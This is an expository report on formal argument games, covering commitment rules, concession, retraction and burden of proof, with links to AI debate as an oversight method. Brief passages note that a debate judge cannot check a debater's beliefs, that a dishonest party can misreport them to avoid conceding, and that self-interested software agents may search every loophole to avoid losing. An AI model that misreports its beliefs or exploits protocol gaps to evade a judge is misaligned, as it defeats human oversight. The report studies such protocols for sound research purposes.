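# Argument games, the duty to concede, and AI debate as a method of oversight

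## What is a formal argument game, and what is a concession?

A formal argument game is a set of rules for a dispute between two or more parties. The rules specify which moves a party may make at each point, what each move commits the speaker to, when the dispute ends, and who wins. Philosophers built the first modern games to study fallacies. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law later used such games to model court procedure and exchanges between software agents.

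AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems in which two systems argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker model. The judge's verdict decides which system gets the reward. Like the designers of argument games, the designers of AI debate must write what *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls "rules of the game", which set the moves a debater may make, what a debater may take back, and what counts as losing. AI debate and argument games have separate origins. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) based their proposal on complexity theory (the study of how hard problems are to compute) and on self-play, in which a system learns by playing against itself.

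*Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) compares the main argument games using a short dispute about a car, which contains all the basic moves. Paul says that his car is safe (P1, a claim). Olga asks why (O2, a challenge). Paul answers that it has an airbag (P3, an argument). Olga accepts that the car has an airbag (O4, a concession) but says that it is not safe (O5, a claim). Paul asks why not (P6, a challenge), and she cites recent newspaper reports of airbags going off without cause (O7, an argument). Paul agrees that the newspapers printed this (P8, a concession) but replies that newspapers are a poor source on technical matters (P9, an argument). Olga then gives a different reason, that the car's top speed is very high (O10, an argument). Paul takes back his claim that the car is safe (P11, a retraction).

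Olga makes two moves in a single turn when she concedes that the car has an airbag but denies that it is safe. She also never answers Paul's point about newspapers, and instead returns to his original claim and attacks it with a different argument. Once Paul concedes, the unanswered point no longer matters. Stricter games allow only one move per turn and require it to answer the other party's last move.

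### The parts of a dialogue system

Prakken calls the rules of such an exchange a dialogue system, and reserves the term "argument game" for the narrower case in which the parties only put forward arguments. This report uses "argument game" in the wider sense because concessions and retractions also matter here. A dialogue system has the following parts.

- The topic is the proposition in dispute, written t. In the example it is "Paul's car is safe".
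- The participants have roles. A proponent of t holds a positive view of it, an opponent doubts or denies it, and anyone else present is a neutral third party. An opponent cannot start the dialogue already committed to t.
- The protocol takes the dialogue so far and returns the set of moves allowed next. It may also take account of fixed background knowledge that nobody can dispute, such as the relevant law in a legal case.
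- The commitment rules determine how each move changes what the participants are committed to. The change depends only on the move itself and on the commitments just before it.
- The turn-taking rule picks out who may speak next, which can be more than one person.
- Termination comes when the protocol returns the empty set, so that no legal move remains.
- The outcome rules name the winners and losers. Nobody can be both, and there is a winner only if there is also a loser, which makes a two-party game zero-sum.

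A strategy is a player's plan for choosing among legal moves. Prakken treats strategies as facts about the players, not as part of the game. He also adopts Carlson's 1983 distinction between logic, which gives the conditions under which a proposition is true, and a dialogue system, which gives the conditions under which an utterance is appropriate. An utterance is appropriate if it furthers the dialogue's goal, which here is to resolve a difference of opinion.

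### Five moves and their effect on commitments

A commitment is a proposition that a speaker has publicly taken on. C(d) is the set of a speaker's commitments after a dialogue d, and C(d, m) is the set after the same speaker adds the move m. The symbol ∪ joins two sets, − removes members from a set, and ⊇ means "contains at least". The rules below recur throughout the literature.

| Move | What the speaker does | Effect on the speaker's commitments |
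|---|---|---|
| claim φ | asserts that φ is the case | C(d, m) = C(d) ∪ {φ}; φ goes in |
| why φ | challenges φ and asks for reasons | C(d, m) = C(d); nothing changes |
| φ since S | offers the premises S as reasons for φ | C(d, m) ⊇ C(d) ∪ S; at least the premises go in |
| concede φ | accepts φ from the other party | C(d, m) = C(d) ∪ {φ}; φ goes in |
| retract φ | withdraws φ | C(d, m) = C(d) − {φ}; φ comes out |

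The rule for arguments includes "at least" because systems differ on what else an argument commits the speaker to. In Prakken's own framework, the speaker is also committed to the conclusion. In the system of the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, the speaker is committed to the conditional "if these premises, then this conclusion", so an unstated step can be challenged.

Claiming and conceding have the same effect on a speaker's set of commitments. But Walton and Krabbe record the two kinds of commitment separately, because in their system a speaker must defend claims but not concessions.

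Under these rules, Paul commits himself to the claim that his car is safe at P1, to the airbag at P3, to the newspaper report at P8 and to the unreliability of newspapers at P9. He withdraws the claim that his car is safe at P11. Olga ends up committed to the airbag, the newspaper report, the high top speed and the claim that the car is not safe. So the two agree about the airbag and about what the newspapers printed. Paul has stopped maintaining that his car is safe, but he has not agreed that it is unsafe.

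The designer of a game can choose different rules. In the system Mackenzie published in 1979, when one party claims something, the hearer also becomes committed to it and can drop that commitment only by challenging the claim.

### Why commitments are not beliefs

*A domain specific language for describing diverse systems of dialogue* (Wells and Reed, 2012) traces the idea of commitment in these games to the philosopher Charles Hamblin. He gave each player a commitment store, a running list of what that player has stated or agreed to, which every other player can inspect. A player who states something without believing it is still committed to it. Prakken gives the example of a defendant at a criminal trial who pleads innocence while knowing he is guilty, and so is committed to "I am innocent" without believing it.

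Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, considers a woman who is asked whether she has stopped cheating on her income tax. The question may be reasonable if she admitted to cheating earlier under cross-examination, but otherwise it is unfair, and she can reasonably insist on being asked first whether she ever cheated. A referee can tell the two cases apart by checking the public record of what she conceded, without any view about what is in her mind.

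If the rules ignore beliefs, players can lie. In 2003, Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud instead made the legal moves depend on what each player believes. In their system, a player may concede a claim only if he or she can construct an argument for it, which may draw on the other side's commitments. Prakken, in *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, a later revision of his survey, found a case where these rules force a player to concede a claim she has good reason to challenge. Suppose White believes q, and believes that q implies p, while Black believes that q is false. All these beliefs are equally strong. White claims p. Black can now borrow p from White's commitments and build the trivial argument "p, because p". She has no argument against p, so she must concede it simply because White stated it. She has a sound objection to White's only reason for p, but the rules never let her use it.

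Prakken's simplest repair is to let players reason only from their own beliefs and commitments. That would remove the forced concession, but a referee would still need to know what the players believe to judge whether a move was legal. If the rules refer only to commitments, the referee can judge this from the transcript alone, which seems better for a dispute between parties who may be dishonest.

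### Conceding, retracting and losing

In an argument game, a speaker concedes a particular proposition and can still win, whereas conceding a debate in everyday speech means losing it. Most concessions do little harm to the speaker's case. Olga concedes the point about the airbag and goes on to win. Paul concedes that the newspapers reported faulty airbags but immediately argues that the report proves nothing. Some systems also let a party make a narrower concession by conceding an argument, which means accepting that its premises support its conclusion while keeping the right to dispute the premises.

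A speaker who retracts a statement removes it from their own list of commitments. Wells and Reed distinguish this from denial, in which the speaker adds a contrary commitment. Paul, for example, retracts "safe" but never claims "not safe". A speaker can also "retract" a statement that was never on their list, for instance in answer to a question. In that case, the speaker is only saying that they take no position.

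Conceding or retracting a proposition loses the game only if the outcome rules make it a loss, and that depends on which proposition it is. In the simplest two-party game, the proponent wins as soon as the opponent concedes the topic, and the opponent wins as soon as the proponent retracts it. A party can retract a premise without losing. Paul, for example, could have retracted his argument from the airbag and looked for a better one.

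No rule obliged Paul to give way after Olga mentioned the car's top speed. He could have asked why a fast car is unsafe. An earlier version of the story, in Prakken's *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (2005), ends with Olga's remark, and Paul withdraws nothing. A party who is challenged must typically either give an argument or retract. Prakken warns that this is an obligation only in a loose sense, because some protocols let a party postpone an answer, ignore an irrelevant challenge, or shift the burden of proof back to the challenger. Strictly, a participant's only duty is to make an allowed move on their turn, so a duty to concede exists only where the protocol allows no other move.

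### Who decides the outcome

Prakken classifies persuasion systems by what determines the result. In pure persuasion, the parties' commitments alone determine it. A proponent of the topic t wins exactly when every proponent and opponent of t is committed to t, and an opponent wins exactly when none of them is. The dialogue stops as soon as either condition holds. Under these rules Olga wins at P11, because no one is still committed to the claim that the car is safe. But if the topic had been "Paul's car is not safe", with Olga as its proponent, the same retraction would not have given her the win, since Paul had still not accepted that proposition.

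All other systems are for conflict resolution, where commitments do not fully determine who wins. Legal procedure is the standard case. A court can convict a suspect who maintains his innocence throughout the trial, so he can lose without conceding or retracting anything.

A party to a pure persuasion dialogue who refuses to concede cannot lose, however bad his arguments are, so the quality of the result depends on the parties' willingness to be persuaded. If a third party has the power to decide, a party can lose without conceding, but the result then depends on the third party's judgment. AI debate counts as conflict resolution on this classification, because the judge's verdict settles the matter whether or not either debater concedes. A later question is whether the rules can be used to identify a current winner, the party whom the moves so far favour, when nobody has conceded and no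 judge has ruled.

The purpose of a conversation also affects what conceding means. Paul and Olga are having a persuasion dialogue, one of six types that Walton distinguished. It starts from conflicting points of view and aims to resolve them by argument. *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007) lists the others as negotiation, inquiry, deliberation, information-seeking and eristic dialogue, whose plainest form is the quarrel. Someone who concedes in a negotiation gives up goods or services in the hope of getting something back, without accepting that a proposition is true. In an inquiry, the parties try to prove a conclusion from premises they have already established, so the rules generally do not permit retraction.

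Debate in front of an audience does not fit neatly into any of the six types. Walton and Krabbe class it as a mixture of persuasion and eristic dialogue. Walton observes that each debater's real aim is to win over a third party, often an audience or a referee, and that arguments can do this without being very rational. He is writing about human debaters, such as those in parliaments, and adds that the logical quality of debates varies widely. The same danger applies to any method that relies on a judge.

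### Where the field comes from

Formal disputation dates back to the Middle Ages. In the *obligationes* of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, a respondent accepted a starting proposition, often a false one, and then had to concede whatever followed from it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Medieval Theories of Obligationes*). Dutilh Novaes (2005), in *Medieval obligationes as logical games of consistency maintenance*, reads these exercises as games that the respondent lost by conceding a contradictory set of propositions. The modern subject probably begins with Hamblin's *Fallacies* (1970). His game had no rules for winning and losing, and Walton notes that a player could answer "no commitment" to every question. In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Walton and Krabbe examined when a speaker should stand by a commitment and when he or she may retract it. By then researchers in AI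 and law had also adopted the games. Thomas Gordon's Pleadings Game (1994), which models how the parties to a civil case find out what they disagree about, was the first attempt Prakken knew of to treat legal procedure as a persuasion dialogue. More recently, *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) adopts Prakken's 2006 framework for debates between language models, in which a debater wins when the opponent concedes the debater's original claim.

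## When do a debater's own statements oblige them to concede?

A debater may have to concede a claim that their earlier statements imply. Whether they must accept it depends on how freely the rules let them retract those statements. The games below differ in which implications count and what a speaker may do instead of conceding.

### Silence as consent, and the demand to resolve

*Question-begging in non-cumulative systems* (Mackenzie, 1979) introduced a game called DC, whose rules are meant to prevent circular argument. Two players take turns making one move each, and both have the same moves available. Besides claiming, challenging, questioning and withdrawing, a player can demand that the other "resolve" a conflict among the other player's commitments.

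In DC, silence counts as consent, so a claim commits the hearer as well as the speaker. If the claim answers a challenge, both players also become committed to the conditional that links it to the challenged statement. Suppose Wilma claims p, Bob asks why, and Wilma answers q. Bob is now committed to q and to "if q then p" until he objects. *A method for the computational modelling of dialectical argument with dialogue games* (Bench-Capon, Geldard and Leng, 2000) specifies DC move by move and allows Bob to object by withdrawing his commitment or by challenging the statement. If he challenges it, Wilma must give a reason for it, withdraw it, or show that Bob's own commitments already imply it. If he challenges q, she cannot argue in a circle by giving p as her reason, because his challenge to p is still on record.

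The resolve demand takes two forms. In the first, a player has contradictory commitments and must withdraw one of them on demand. *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999) illustrates this with a man who says he never answers a question, then agrees that he has just answered one, and has to retreat to saying that he sometimes does. In the second, a player has challenged or withdrawn a statement that their other commitments imply, and must either affirm it or withdraw one of the commitments that imply it.

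Only "immediate" consequences count. A player committed to p, "if p then q" and "if q then r" is answerable for q but not yet for r, since people do not see every consequence of what they say. An opponent who wants r must first get the player to accept q and then make a second demand, and the player can back out at each step. But the player cannot back out by rejecting the logic itself, because DC forbids challenging or withdrawing a conditional whose conclusion follows immediately from its own premises, such as "if p, and if p then q, then q".

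The dispute about Paul's car shows how a hearer can become committed to claims by not challenging them. Olga has asked why the car is safe, and Paul has answered that it has an airbag. If she replies only that the car is not safe, she leaves unchallenged both the claim that it has an airbag and the claim that if it has one, it is safe. Together these imply that the car is safe, so Paul could demand that she resolve the conflict. She could do so without accepting that the car is safe by withdrawing the conditional, which is the claim she wants to dispute.

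In DC, a player must repair a conflict only when the other player notices it and demands a repair. Failing to defend a claim has no further consequence, because the game has no rules for winning or ending. Prakken points out that the players may even exchange wholly unrelated claims. According to Wells and Reed, the rules also leave the players to decide which inferences count as immediate, so two referees could disagree about whether a demand was proper.

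### Answering every premise

In Walton and Krabbe's permissive persuasion dialogue (PPD), from their 1995 book, players may not stay silent. The players, White and Black, each start with a declared list of assertions and concessions. In their first turns, each must concede or challenge every one of the other's initial assertions. After that, each turn must answer every move in the previous turn except concessions. A player who faces an argument must concede or challenge each premise, including the hidden premise, which is the conditional linking the stated premises to the conclusion.

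A player must defend assertions but not concessions. Krabbe explains that conceding a statement only lets the other side use it in an argument. In one of his examples, Peter asks Olga whether she agrees that the almanac is right about the weather. She says yes, and Peter asks her why she thinks so. Krabbe calls this a subtle straw man, because Olga agreed to the statement but did not undertake to prove it. Every assertion also counts as a concession, so a player can build an argument from anything the other has asserted or conceded.

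Under a further rule, a player whose commitments logically imply one of the other player's assertions must either concede the assertion or retract one of the commitments that imply it. A player cannot retract a statement that his or her remaining commitments imply.

When Prakken tries to replay the car dispute under these rules, Olga quickly gets into difficulty. She concedes that the car has an airbag. If she also concedes the hidden premise that a car with an airbag is safe, she must concede that Paul's car is safe. If she challenges the premise, Paul must argue for it in his next turn, which he never does in the original story. Because PPD's logic is deductive and its rules do not allow counterarguments, she cannot say that an airbag is a good reason to think a car safe but that the car's high speed outweighs it.

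### A worked example of a forced choice

A longer example in Prakken's review illustrates the rule. White asserts a, which Black doubts. Black starts with f among her concessions. The table leaves out moves irrelevant to a.

| Turn | What happens | Black's relevant commitments afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | White has asserted a; Black has conceded f | f |
| Black's first | Black challenges a, and uses j as a premise in an argument for a claim of her own | f, j |
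| White's second | White concedes j, then argues "a since f and j" | f, j |
| Black's second | Black concedes "if f and j, then a" | f, j, "if f and j, then a" |
| Same turn | Black retracts f | j, "if f and j, then a" |

White takes both premises, f and j, from statements Black is already committed to. Black may not challenge her own commitments, so she cannot ask White to prove either premise unless she first retracts it. The only part of his argument she can challenge straight away is the hidden premise, and she concedes it.

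Her three commitments now imply a, so in the same turn she must either concede a or retract f, j or the conditional. She retracts f.

The example does not explain why she chooses f, but her options are easy to compare. Conceding a would lose her the dispute about a. Retracting j would damage her own argument, which uses j as a premise. She has only just conceded the conditional, and could have challenged it instead if she wanted to resist it. She never undertook to defend f, and nothing else in her case depends on it. White asserted f when he used it as a premise, so he must defend it if she now challenges it. If the exchange stopped here, neither side would have won the dispute about a, because White still maintains a and Black has not accepted it.

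White has shown that Black cannot hold f, j and the conditional while continuing to doubt a, but he has not shown which of these she should give up. Her statements therefore oblige her either to accept a or to retract one of the statements that together imply it. She is obliged to accept a only if the rules forbid her to retract.

### The rigorous game

Walton and Krabbe's rigorous persuasion dialogue (RPD) closes this gap. Devereux and Reed summarise the basic version, RPD0, in *Strategic Argumentation in Rigorous Persuasion Dialogue*. The proponent always has the initiative. The opponent may only challenge or concede what the proponent asserts, and cannot retract a concession. The proponent may raise a limited number of new questions, and must otherwise rely on what the opponent has already said.

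The opponent can lose either by conceding the proposition in dispute or by being inconsistent. They are inconsistent if they challenge a statement they have already conceded or concede its opposite. Inconsistency counts as a loss because in classical logic a contradiction implies every proposition, including the one in dispute.

Devereux and Reed also designed a close variant of RPD0 and listed the remarks that end it. Either player loses by saying "I give up!" The proponent wins by saying "You said so yourself!" when the opponent has challenged one of her own commitments, or "Your position is absurd!" when the opponent has conceded a statement she challenged earlier.

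Suppose Black is the opponent in a rigorous dialogue and has already conceded f, j and "if f and j, then a". White asserts "f and j" and asks her to respond to the conditional. If she accepts a, she loses. If she challenges f or j, White can press the point until she has challenged her own concession, and then end the game. She cannot retract f, which is the move that saved her in PPD.

By winning this way, White proves only that a follows from Black's concessions, one of which may be false. As Prakken notes, rigorous dialogues concern the logical implications of what the participants have accepted. Devereux and Reed add that an opponent who reasons perfectly can avoid the second way of losing. She can work out how each new assertion relates to her position, so she never challenges a statement her position implies or concedes one that contradicts it. Two kinds of opponent therefore lose under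 the rigid rules, those whose concessions imply the claim and those who make mistakes.

Krabbe describes how he and Walton embedded the rigorous game in a larger, permissive dialogue. If a player refuses to concede a statement that the other player thinks her position clearly implies, the other player may demand a rigorous sub-dialogue about it. If he loses, the permissive dialogue resumes where it left off. If he wins, she must concede the statement. After the rigorous part, she can again retract concessions, but she may retract the statement only if she also retracts at least one of the concessions he used to win. She can therefore no longer accept all the premises while rejecting the conclusion.

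### How freely should a speaker be able to retract?

Krabbe calls the underlying difficulty the problem of retraction. If players can retract whatever they like, no dispute ever has to end. In one of Hamblin's games, both players can keep withdrawing commitments forever. If a player admits that a witness is trustworthy but begins to doubt the witness after hearing the conclusion drawn from this, the other player has wasted effort on a case that needed the admission.

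A ban on retraction would be just as bad, because the exchange is meant to reach agreement, and that requires somebody to change position. Krabbe also argues that someone who never retracts, even when faced with cogent arguments, would hardly count as a reasonable discussant. A speaker who has contradicted himself can become consistent again only by retracting something.

His solution is to make the right to retract depend on the kind of commitment.

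| Commitment | Must the speaker defend it? | May the speaker retract it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Yes, if challenged | Yes, but other parts of the speaker's case may fall with it |
| Free concession | No | Yes, without giving a reason |
| Presumption, such as the general reliability of an almanac | No | Yes, but the speaker must justify doing so |
| Principle, a deeply held commitment that the other party has brought to light | No | Not within the same dialogue |
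| Axiom, which both parties accept for the whole dialogue | No | Only by abandoning the dialogue |

Krabbe thinks even a free concession should be "somewhat sticky", so retracting one has further consequences. Under one rule, a player who retracts a premise of their own argument must also retract the premises that worked together with it and any reasons given in its support. Krabbe later accepted Chris Reed's correction that the rule should apply only when the premises depend on one another, because an independent reason for the same conclusion can still hold after another is retracted.

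Under a second rule, a player who concedes all the premises of the other party's argument must concede its conclusion, so a player who rejects the conclusion must also reject a premise. If the other party supported that premise with a further argument, the player must reject a premise of that argument too. In Krabbe's example, Peter says that the skating weather will hold because the almanac says so, and that he knows this from John. Olga accepts that John told him, but then declines to agree about the weather and questions whether the almanac really said so and what exactly John said. She can do this freely unless she has used John's report in an argument of her own, in which case she damages that argument.

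Walton's game CB+ uses a penalty instead. As Wells and Reed describe it, a player may disown a statement that follows from their commitments, but risks losing the points they have scored so far, and therefore the game. The penalty leaves players free to correct mistakes, but it is as severe for an honest player as for an evasive one.

Prakken's 2005 framework makes commitments hard to retract in a different way. A player can retract a claim or premise only in reply to a challenge. A stricter version also requires every reply to be relevant, meaning roughly that it must bear on who is currently winning. Under that rule, a player sometimes cannot retract even a challenged statement. Prakken hopes these limits will make players careful about what they claim, but he gives an example in which they do harm.

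A proponent argues for p from two premises, q and r, and supports q with a reason s. The opponent challenges s, so the proponent reasonably replaces it with a different reason for q. The opponent then attacks r with an argument that starts from "not s". The proponent has a good answer, but it also uses "not s" as a premise. He cannot give it, because he is still committed to s and a further rule forbids him to make his commitments inconsistent. He cannot retract s either, since he has already replaced it and a retraction would now be irrelevant. He therefore has no winning strategy, even though the statements the two players have put forward justify p.

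Prakken also sketches a more forgiving rule in the same paper, which lets players contradict themselves and lets the other side exploit the contradiction. Suppose a proponent has supported one premise with s and another with "not s". The opponent uses both statements to argue against him. When he challenges s, she answers in effect that he said it himself. He can then retract s, give a new reason for the first premise, and become the current winner again. He has had to do extra work and give up a bad reason, but he can still win the dispute. This seems a better way to treat honest mistakes, although it depends on the opponent spotting the contradiction.

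### Duties that depend on belief

In the belief-based systems of Parsons and colleagues, an agent's "acceptance attitude" determines whether it must concede a claim. Prakken's review distinguishes three such attitudes.

- A credulous agent accepts a claim if it can construct any argument for it.
- A cautious agent accepts it only if, in addition, it cannot construct a stronger counterargument.
- A skeptical agent accepts it only if it can construct an argument that stands up against the counterarguments, by a test (grounded semantics) that a later section explains.

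Three "assertion attitudes" set matching conditions for making a claim. A confident agent needs only an argument for the claim, a careful agent needs one without a stronger counterargument, and a thoughtful agent needs one that passes the skeptical test. In the protocol that Prakken examines, an agent that hears a claim must concede it if its acceptance attitude allows. If it can't concede, it must assert the opposite if its assertion attitude allows, and otherwise challenge the claim.

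These rules make it harder to evade a concession, because an agent that drops an inconvenient commitment keeps its beliefs and so may still have to concede. They also let researchers prove theorems about the results. Parsons and McBurney showed that under one protocol, whenever both agents end up committed to the topic, their combined beliefs support it. This does not always hold for another protocol in the same family.

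Agents can also fail to agree on a claim that their combined beliefs favour. Suppose White believes q and "if q then p", while Black believes "not p" less strongly. White claims p without giving reasons. If a bare claim has the lowest priority, a cautious Black has a stronger belief against it and must claim "not p". White must then ask why. Black can only offer "not p" as its own support, and the rule against repetition ends the dialogue before White can state q.

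A more serious weakness is that a referee cannot check compliance from the transcript. In the dispute about Paul's car, Paul claims that the car is safe, and Olga has an argument that it is not, but his arguments can match hers. If she has a confident assertion attitude, she must reply that the car is not safe, and asking "why?" would break the rules. If she has a thoughtful one, she can only ask "why?". The same question, asked with the same beliefs, can therefore break or follow the rules depending on an internal setting.

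A referee would therefore need to know Olga's beliefs, her attitudes, how strongly she holds each belief and which arguments she can construct. If she wants to avoid conceding, she can misreport all of this. Prakken says that a protocol has a "public semantics" if the legal moves never depend on the players' beliefs, and the attitude-based protocols lack one. In his 2005 paper he suggests treating the attitudes as advice to players about how to play well. He also warns that software agents programmed to be self-interested will search every possibility to avoid losing, so conventions that work among cooperative people may need to become explicit rules.

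Rules about commitments are not always easy to check either. PPD has no public semantics, because Walton and Krabbe gave each player a private store of "dark-side" commitments, deep convictions that the player may not be aware of. A player who is asked whether they seriously question a statement in their own dark-side store must concede it. Wells and Reed found no rule in PPD for how statements enter these stores. Even a referee who can see every commitment may still struggle to work out what a long list of them implies. DC's restriction to immediate consequences makes this easier only if the players have agreed on a list of permitted inferences.

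Like this referee, the judge in an AI debate reads what the debaters say and cannot rely on their reports of what they believe. This suggests that a judge could require a debater to give up one of two conflicting statements in the transcript, perhaps after cross-examination had brought them out. The judge could not verify that a debater had conceded everything it found convincing.

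## Who has to prove what, and when must a failed case be given up?

A party whose statements are consistent can still lose a dispute by failing to prove what they had to prove. The burden of proof is the duty to support a claim with reasons, and a party who fails to do so loses the point. Instead of a burden of proof, one of Hamblin's early systems used a simpler idea of "initiative", which Walton (2011), in *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System*, compares to having the upper hand as the argument moves back and forth. Walton's own account of the burden draws heavily on law.

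### Who carries the burden, and what shifts

Suppose Anna transferred £500 to Ben in March and now sues him to get it back. She says it was a loan, and he says it was a gift.

Walton (2010) divides a dialogue into an opening, an argumentation stage and a closing. The parties settle the global burden of proof at the opening, and each party then takes on a local burden for every argument it makes. Anna carries the global burden because she is making the claim against Ben. If Ben argues that the money was a birthday present, he takes on a local burden for that argument, but the global burden stays with Anna.

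Lawyers draw finer distinctions between burdens of proof. *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010) describes three that Prakken and the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor separated.

| Burden | What it requires | What determines it | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Proving a proposition to a set standard in order to win | The law, which fixes it for the whole trial | Anna must prove that the money was a loan |
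| Production | Offering enough evidence for the court to consider the matter | The law | Anna must offer some evidence of a loan |
| Tactical | Adding to one's case now, or risking defeat | Each advocate's estimate of how the case stands | It falls on whoever would lose if the hearing ended now |

Anna shows the court a bank record of the transfer and a text message in which Ben promises to pay her back in June. If the hearing ended here, Ben would probably lose, so the tactical burden is on him. No rule requires him to reply, but silence would be risky. He produces earlier messages which suggest that he was promising to pay for some concert tickets. Now Anna risks losing, so the tactical burden is on her. It has moved twice, but the burden of persuasion has stayed with her.

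Anna loses if the judge thinks a loan and a gift equally likely, even though Ben has not shown that the money was a gift and nobody has refuted her claim. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called this the risk of nonpersuasion. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) examines his example, in which A wants M to do something and bears the risk that M will do nothing because of doubt. Wigmore thought the same risk arises whenever one person tries to persuade another, whether in a market, at home or in court.

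The parties may also disagree about who has to prove a point. Suppose Ben admits that the money was a loan but says he has repaid it. If the rule is "a borrower who has not repaid owes the money", Anna must prove that he has not repaid. If the rule is "a borrower owes the money unless he has repaid it", repayment is an exception, and Ben must prove it. In *Dialogues About the Burden of Proof*, Prakken, Reed and Walton (2005) extended a persuasion game so that the players can argue within it about who has to prove what. They observe that these disputes are often implicitly about the exact form of a rule.

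When both sides assert something, each must defend its own claim, which leaves the question of who goes first. *A Pragmatic View Of The Burden Of Proof* (2002) says the parties should settle this at the opening of the discussion.

### The rule for closing a discussion

A court can decide that Anna has failed to prove her case, but two people arguing without a judge need a rule for when one of them must give way. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst supplied one in pragma-dialectics, a theory that treats argument as a way to resolve a difference of opinion reasonably. In their ideal model, the critical discussion, the parties first state their disagreement, then agree on starting points and rules, then argue, and finally establish the result.

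Under the closing rule in the 2004 version of the theory, the proponent must retract the standpoint (the claim in dispute) if the opponent has conclusively attacked it. The opponent must retract their doubt if the proponent has conclusively defended the standpoint. Otherwise neither has to retract anything.

*Predicaments of the Concluding Stage* (Krabbe, 2007) illustrates the need for such a rule with a textbook character, Mrs Hans, who opposes a plan for her department store to employ former prisoners. After hearing the arguments, she admits that she can't really say anything more against the plan, but says she still can't agree to it. Under the closing rule, she must either drop her opposition or find something in the case to question.

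### What counts as conclusive?

If "conclusive" meant beyond all criticism, the rule would almost never apply. The philosopher Ralph Johnson required a conclusive argument to have unimpeachable premises and the strongest possible link to its conclusion, to withstand every legitimate criticism, and to be regarded as conclusive. He argued that no argument has ever met all these conditions. Krabbe largely agrees. He notes that a critic could question even Euclid's proof that there is no greatest prime number, by rejecting the logic it uses or denying that arbitrarily large numbers can be multiplied.

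Van Eemeren and Grootendorst use the word in a weaker sense, relative to one discussion. Before arguing, the parties agree on a list of propositions that neither will question. They also agree on ways to check new information, such as consulting a reference work, and on tests for whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Krabbe condenses their rules into a recursive definition of a successful defence:

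1. A premise, an inference or the standpoint itself is successfully defended if it passes an agreed test.
2. A premise or the standpoint is also successfully defended if the proponent gives an argument for it in which every premise and the inference either went unquestioned or is itself successfully defended.
3. Nothing else counts as a successful defence.

The second clause applies only if the opponent has had every opportunity to ask questions. A defence of the standpoint is conclusive if it meets the definition.

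Suppose Anna and Ben try to settle the matter between themselves, and agree to accept whatever their bank records show. Anna argues that Ben owes her £500 because she transferred the money and he promised to repay it. Ben questions both premises but not the inference. The bank records confirm the transfer, so the first premise passes an agreed test. Anna supports the second with the text message, and Ben does not question what the message meant. Her defence is now conclusive, and Ben must retract his doubt. If the bank had no record of a transfer and Anna had no other argument, she would have to retract her claim.

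The rule does not require a change of mind in either case. *Putting Pragma-Dialectics into Practice* makes clear that a critical discussion cannot guarantee that the parties will stop disagreeing. Anna's retraction also does not establish that the money was a gift. Establishing that would need a separate discussion, as Visser (2016) explains in *A dialogue game for critical discussion*.

The third part of the closing rule, under which nobody retracts anything, never applies if both parties have had their full say. An attack on a premise succeeds when the premise fails its tests and the proponent has no successful argument for it, in other words, when the premise has no successful defence. Krabbe concludes that every contested standpoint is either conclusively defended or conclusively attacked by the time the discussion closes. The proponent therefore runs the same risk as Anna in court, because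 a case that falls short counts as a defeat.

Visser also turned part of the model into a small formal game in *A Formal Perspective On The Pragma-Dialectical Discussion Model* (2014). The proponent may give only one argument, with one premise. The opponent may accept it, challenge the premise or challenge the inference, but may not repeat a challenge. The proponent can answer a challenge by asking for the agreed test. The duty to concede or retract is strict, because the rules then leave only one legal move. If the premise and the inference have both passed, the opponent must accept the argument, and the proponent wins. If either fails, the opponent declares a successful attack, and the proponent must then retract.

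### Who decides that the argument is over?

The definition depends on both parties having had their say, but either may later think of something new. Ben might remember the concert tickets an hour after accepting that he owes the money. Krabbe recalls that, as boys, he and his brother ended arguments by stating an opinion and shouting "Bang!", and later lengthened the formula because this was too easy. A critical discussion needs a fairer method that still prevents endless delay.

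Krabbe lets the parties decide when to close the discussion. Either may propose closing it at any time. If the other agrees, the discussion closes and both count as having had their say. If the other refuses, the proposer incurs a small penalty, which discourages needless interruptions. The discussion also closes if both parties pass in consecutive turns.

This method protects a party who still has something to say, but it does little to stop one who is stalling. Ben faces no penalty for refusing to close, so he can refuse whenever he is behind. Krabbe accepts that the parties may never reach the closing stage.

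### What a neutral third party changes

In a critical discussion, either party can prevent a result by rejecting a proposed test or refusing to end the discussion. A judge takes away both powers. Ben can keep insisting that the text message proves nothing, but Anna now has to persuade the judge instead of Ben. At the end of the trial, the judge or jury decides the case on all the evidence.

Some third parties have no such discretion. The moves in Bench-Capon's Toulmin Diagram Game are based on the parts of an everyday argument, and its referee never has more than one legal move. Prakken remarks that the designers could have written the referee's part into the rules instead.

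Prakken suggests that a referee take a more active role when a player keeps asking "why?" to avoid losing. Suppose Anna relies on the text message, and Ben asks why anyone should believe it is genuine. She says that it came from his number. He asks how she knows that, then why the phone company's records are reliable, and so on. Each answer gives him a new premise to challenge. Prakken would let the referee respond to a challenge by reversing the burden of proof on that point. Ben must then argue that the message is not genuine, rather than just ask for more reasons.

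The reversal concerns only the point Ben challenged, so Anna must still prove that the money was a loan. It could still be unfair if the message survives only on Anna's phone, because Ben may have good reason to doubt it but no way to show that it is false. The referee has to judge whether a challenge is serious and which party is better placed to produce the evidence. A judge in an AI debate, who knows less than the debaters, might find that hard.

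Gordon's Pleadings Game instead lets a party challenge a challenge. The disputed claim then goes to trial, which ends the exchange without deciding who was right.

### Can a contest serve a shared aim?

Some theorists of argument think it is a mistake that these rules produce winners and losers. Michael Gilbert prefers "creative" arguments, in which both people are willing to reconsider their positions, to "attached" ones, in which each has a stake in one conclusion winning. Josina Makau and Debian Marty argue that people who mainly want to win can hardly deliberate well together.

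In *Winning and Losing for Arguers*, Krabbe (2009) replies by separating two senses of "winning". In the victory sense, one party wins only if the other loses. In the benefit sense, a party wins by gaining something, so both can win the same discussion. If Ben has to retract his doubt, Anna wins in the victory sense, but Ben may also benefit by learning that he had forgotten a promise.

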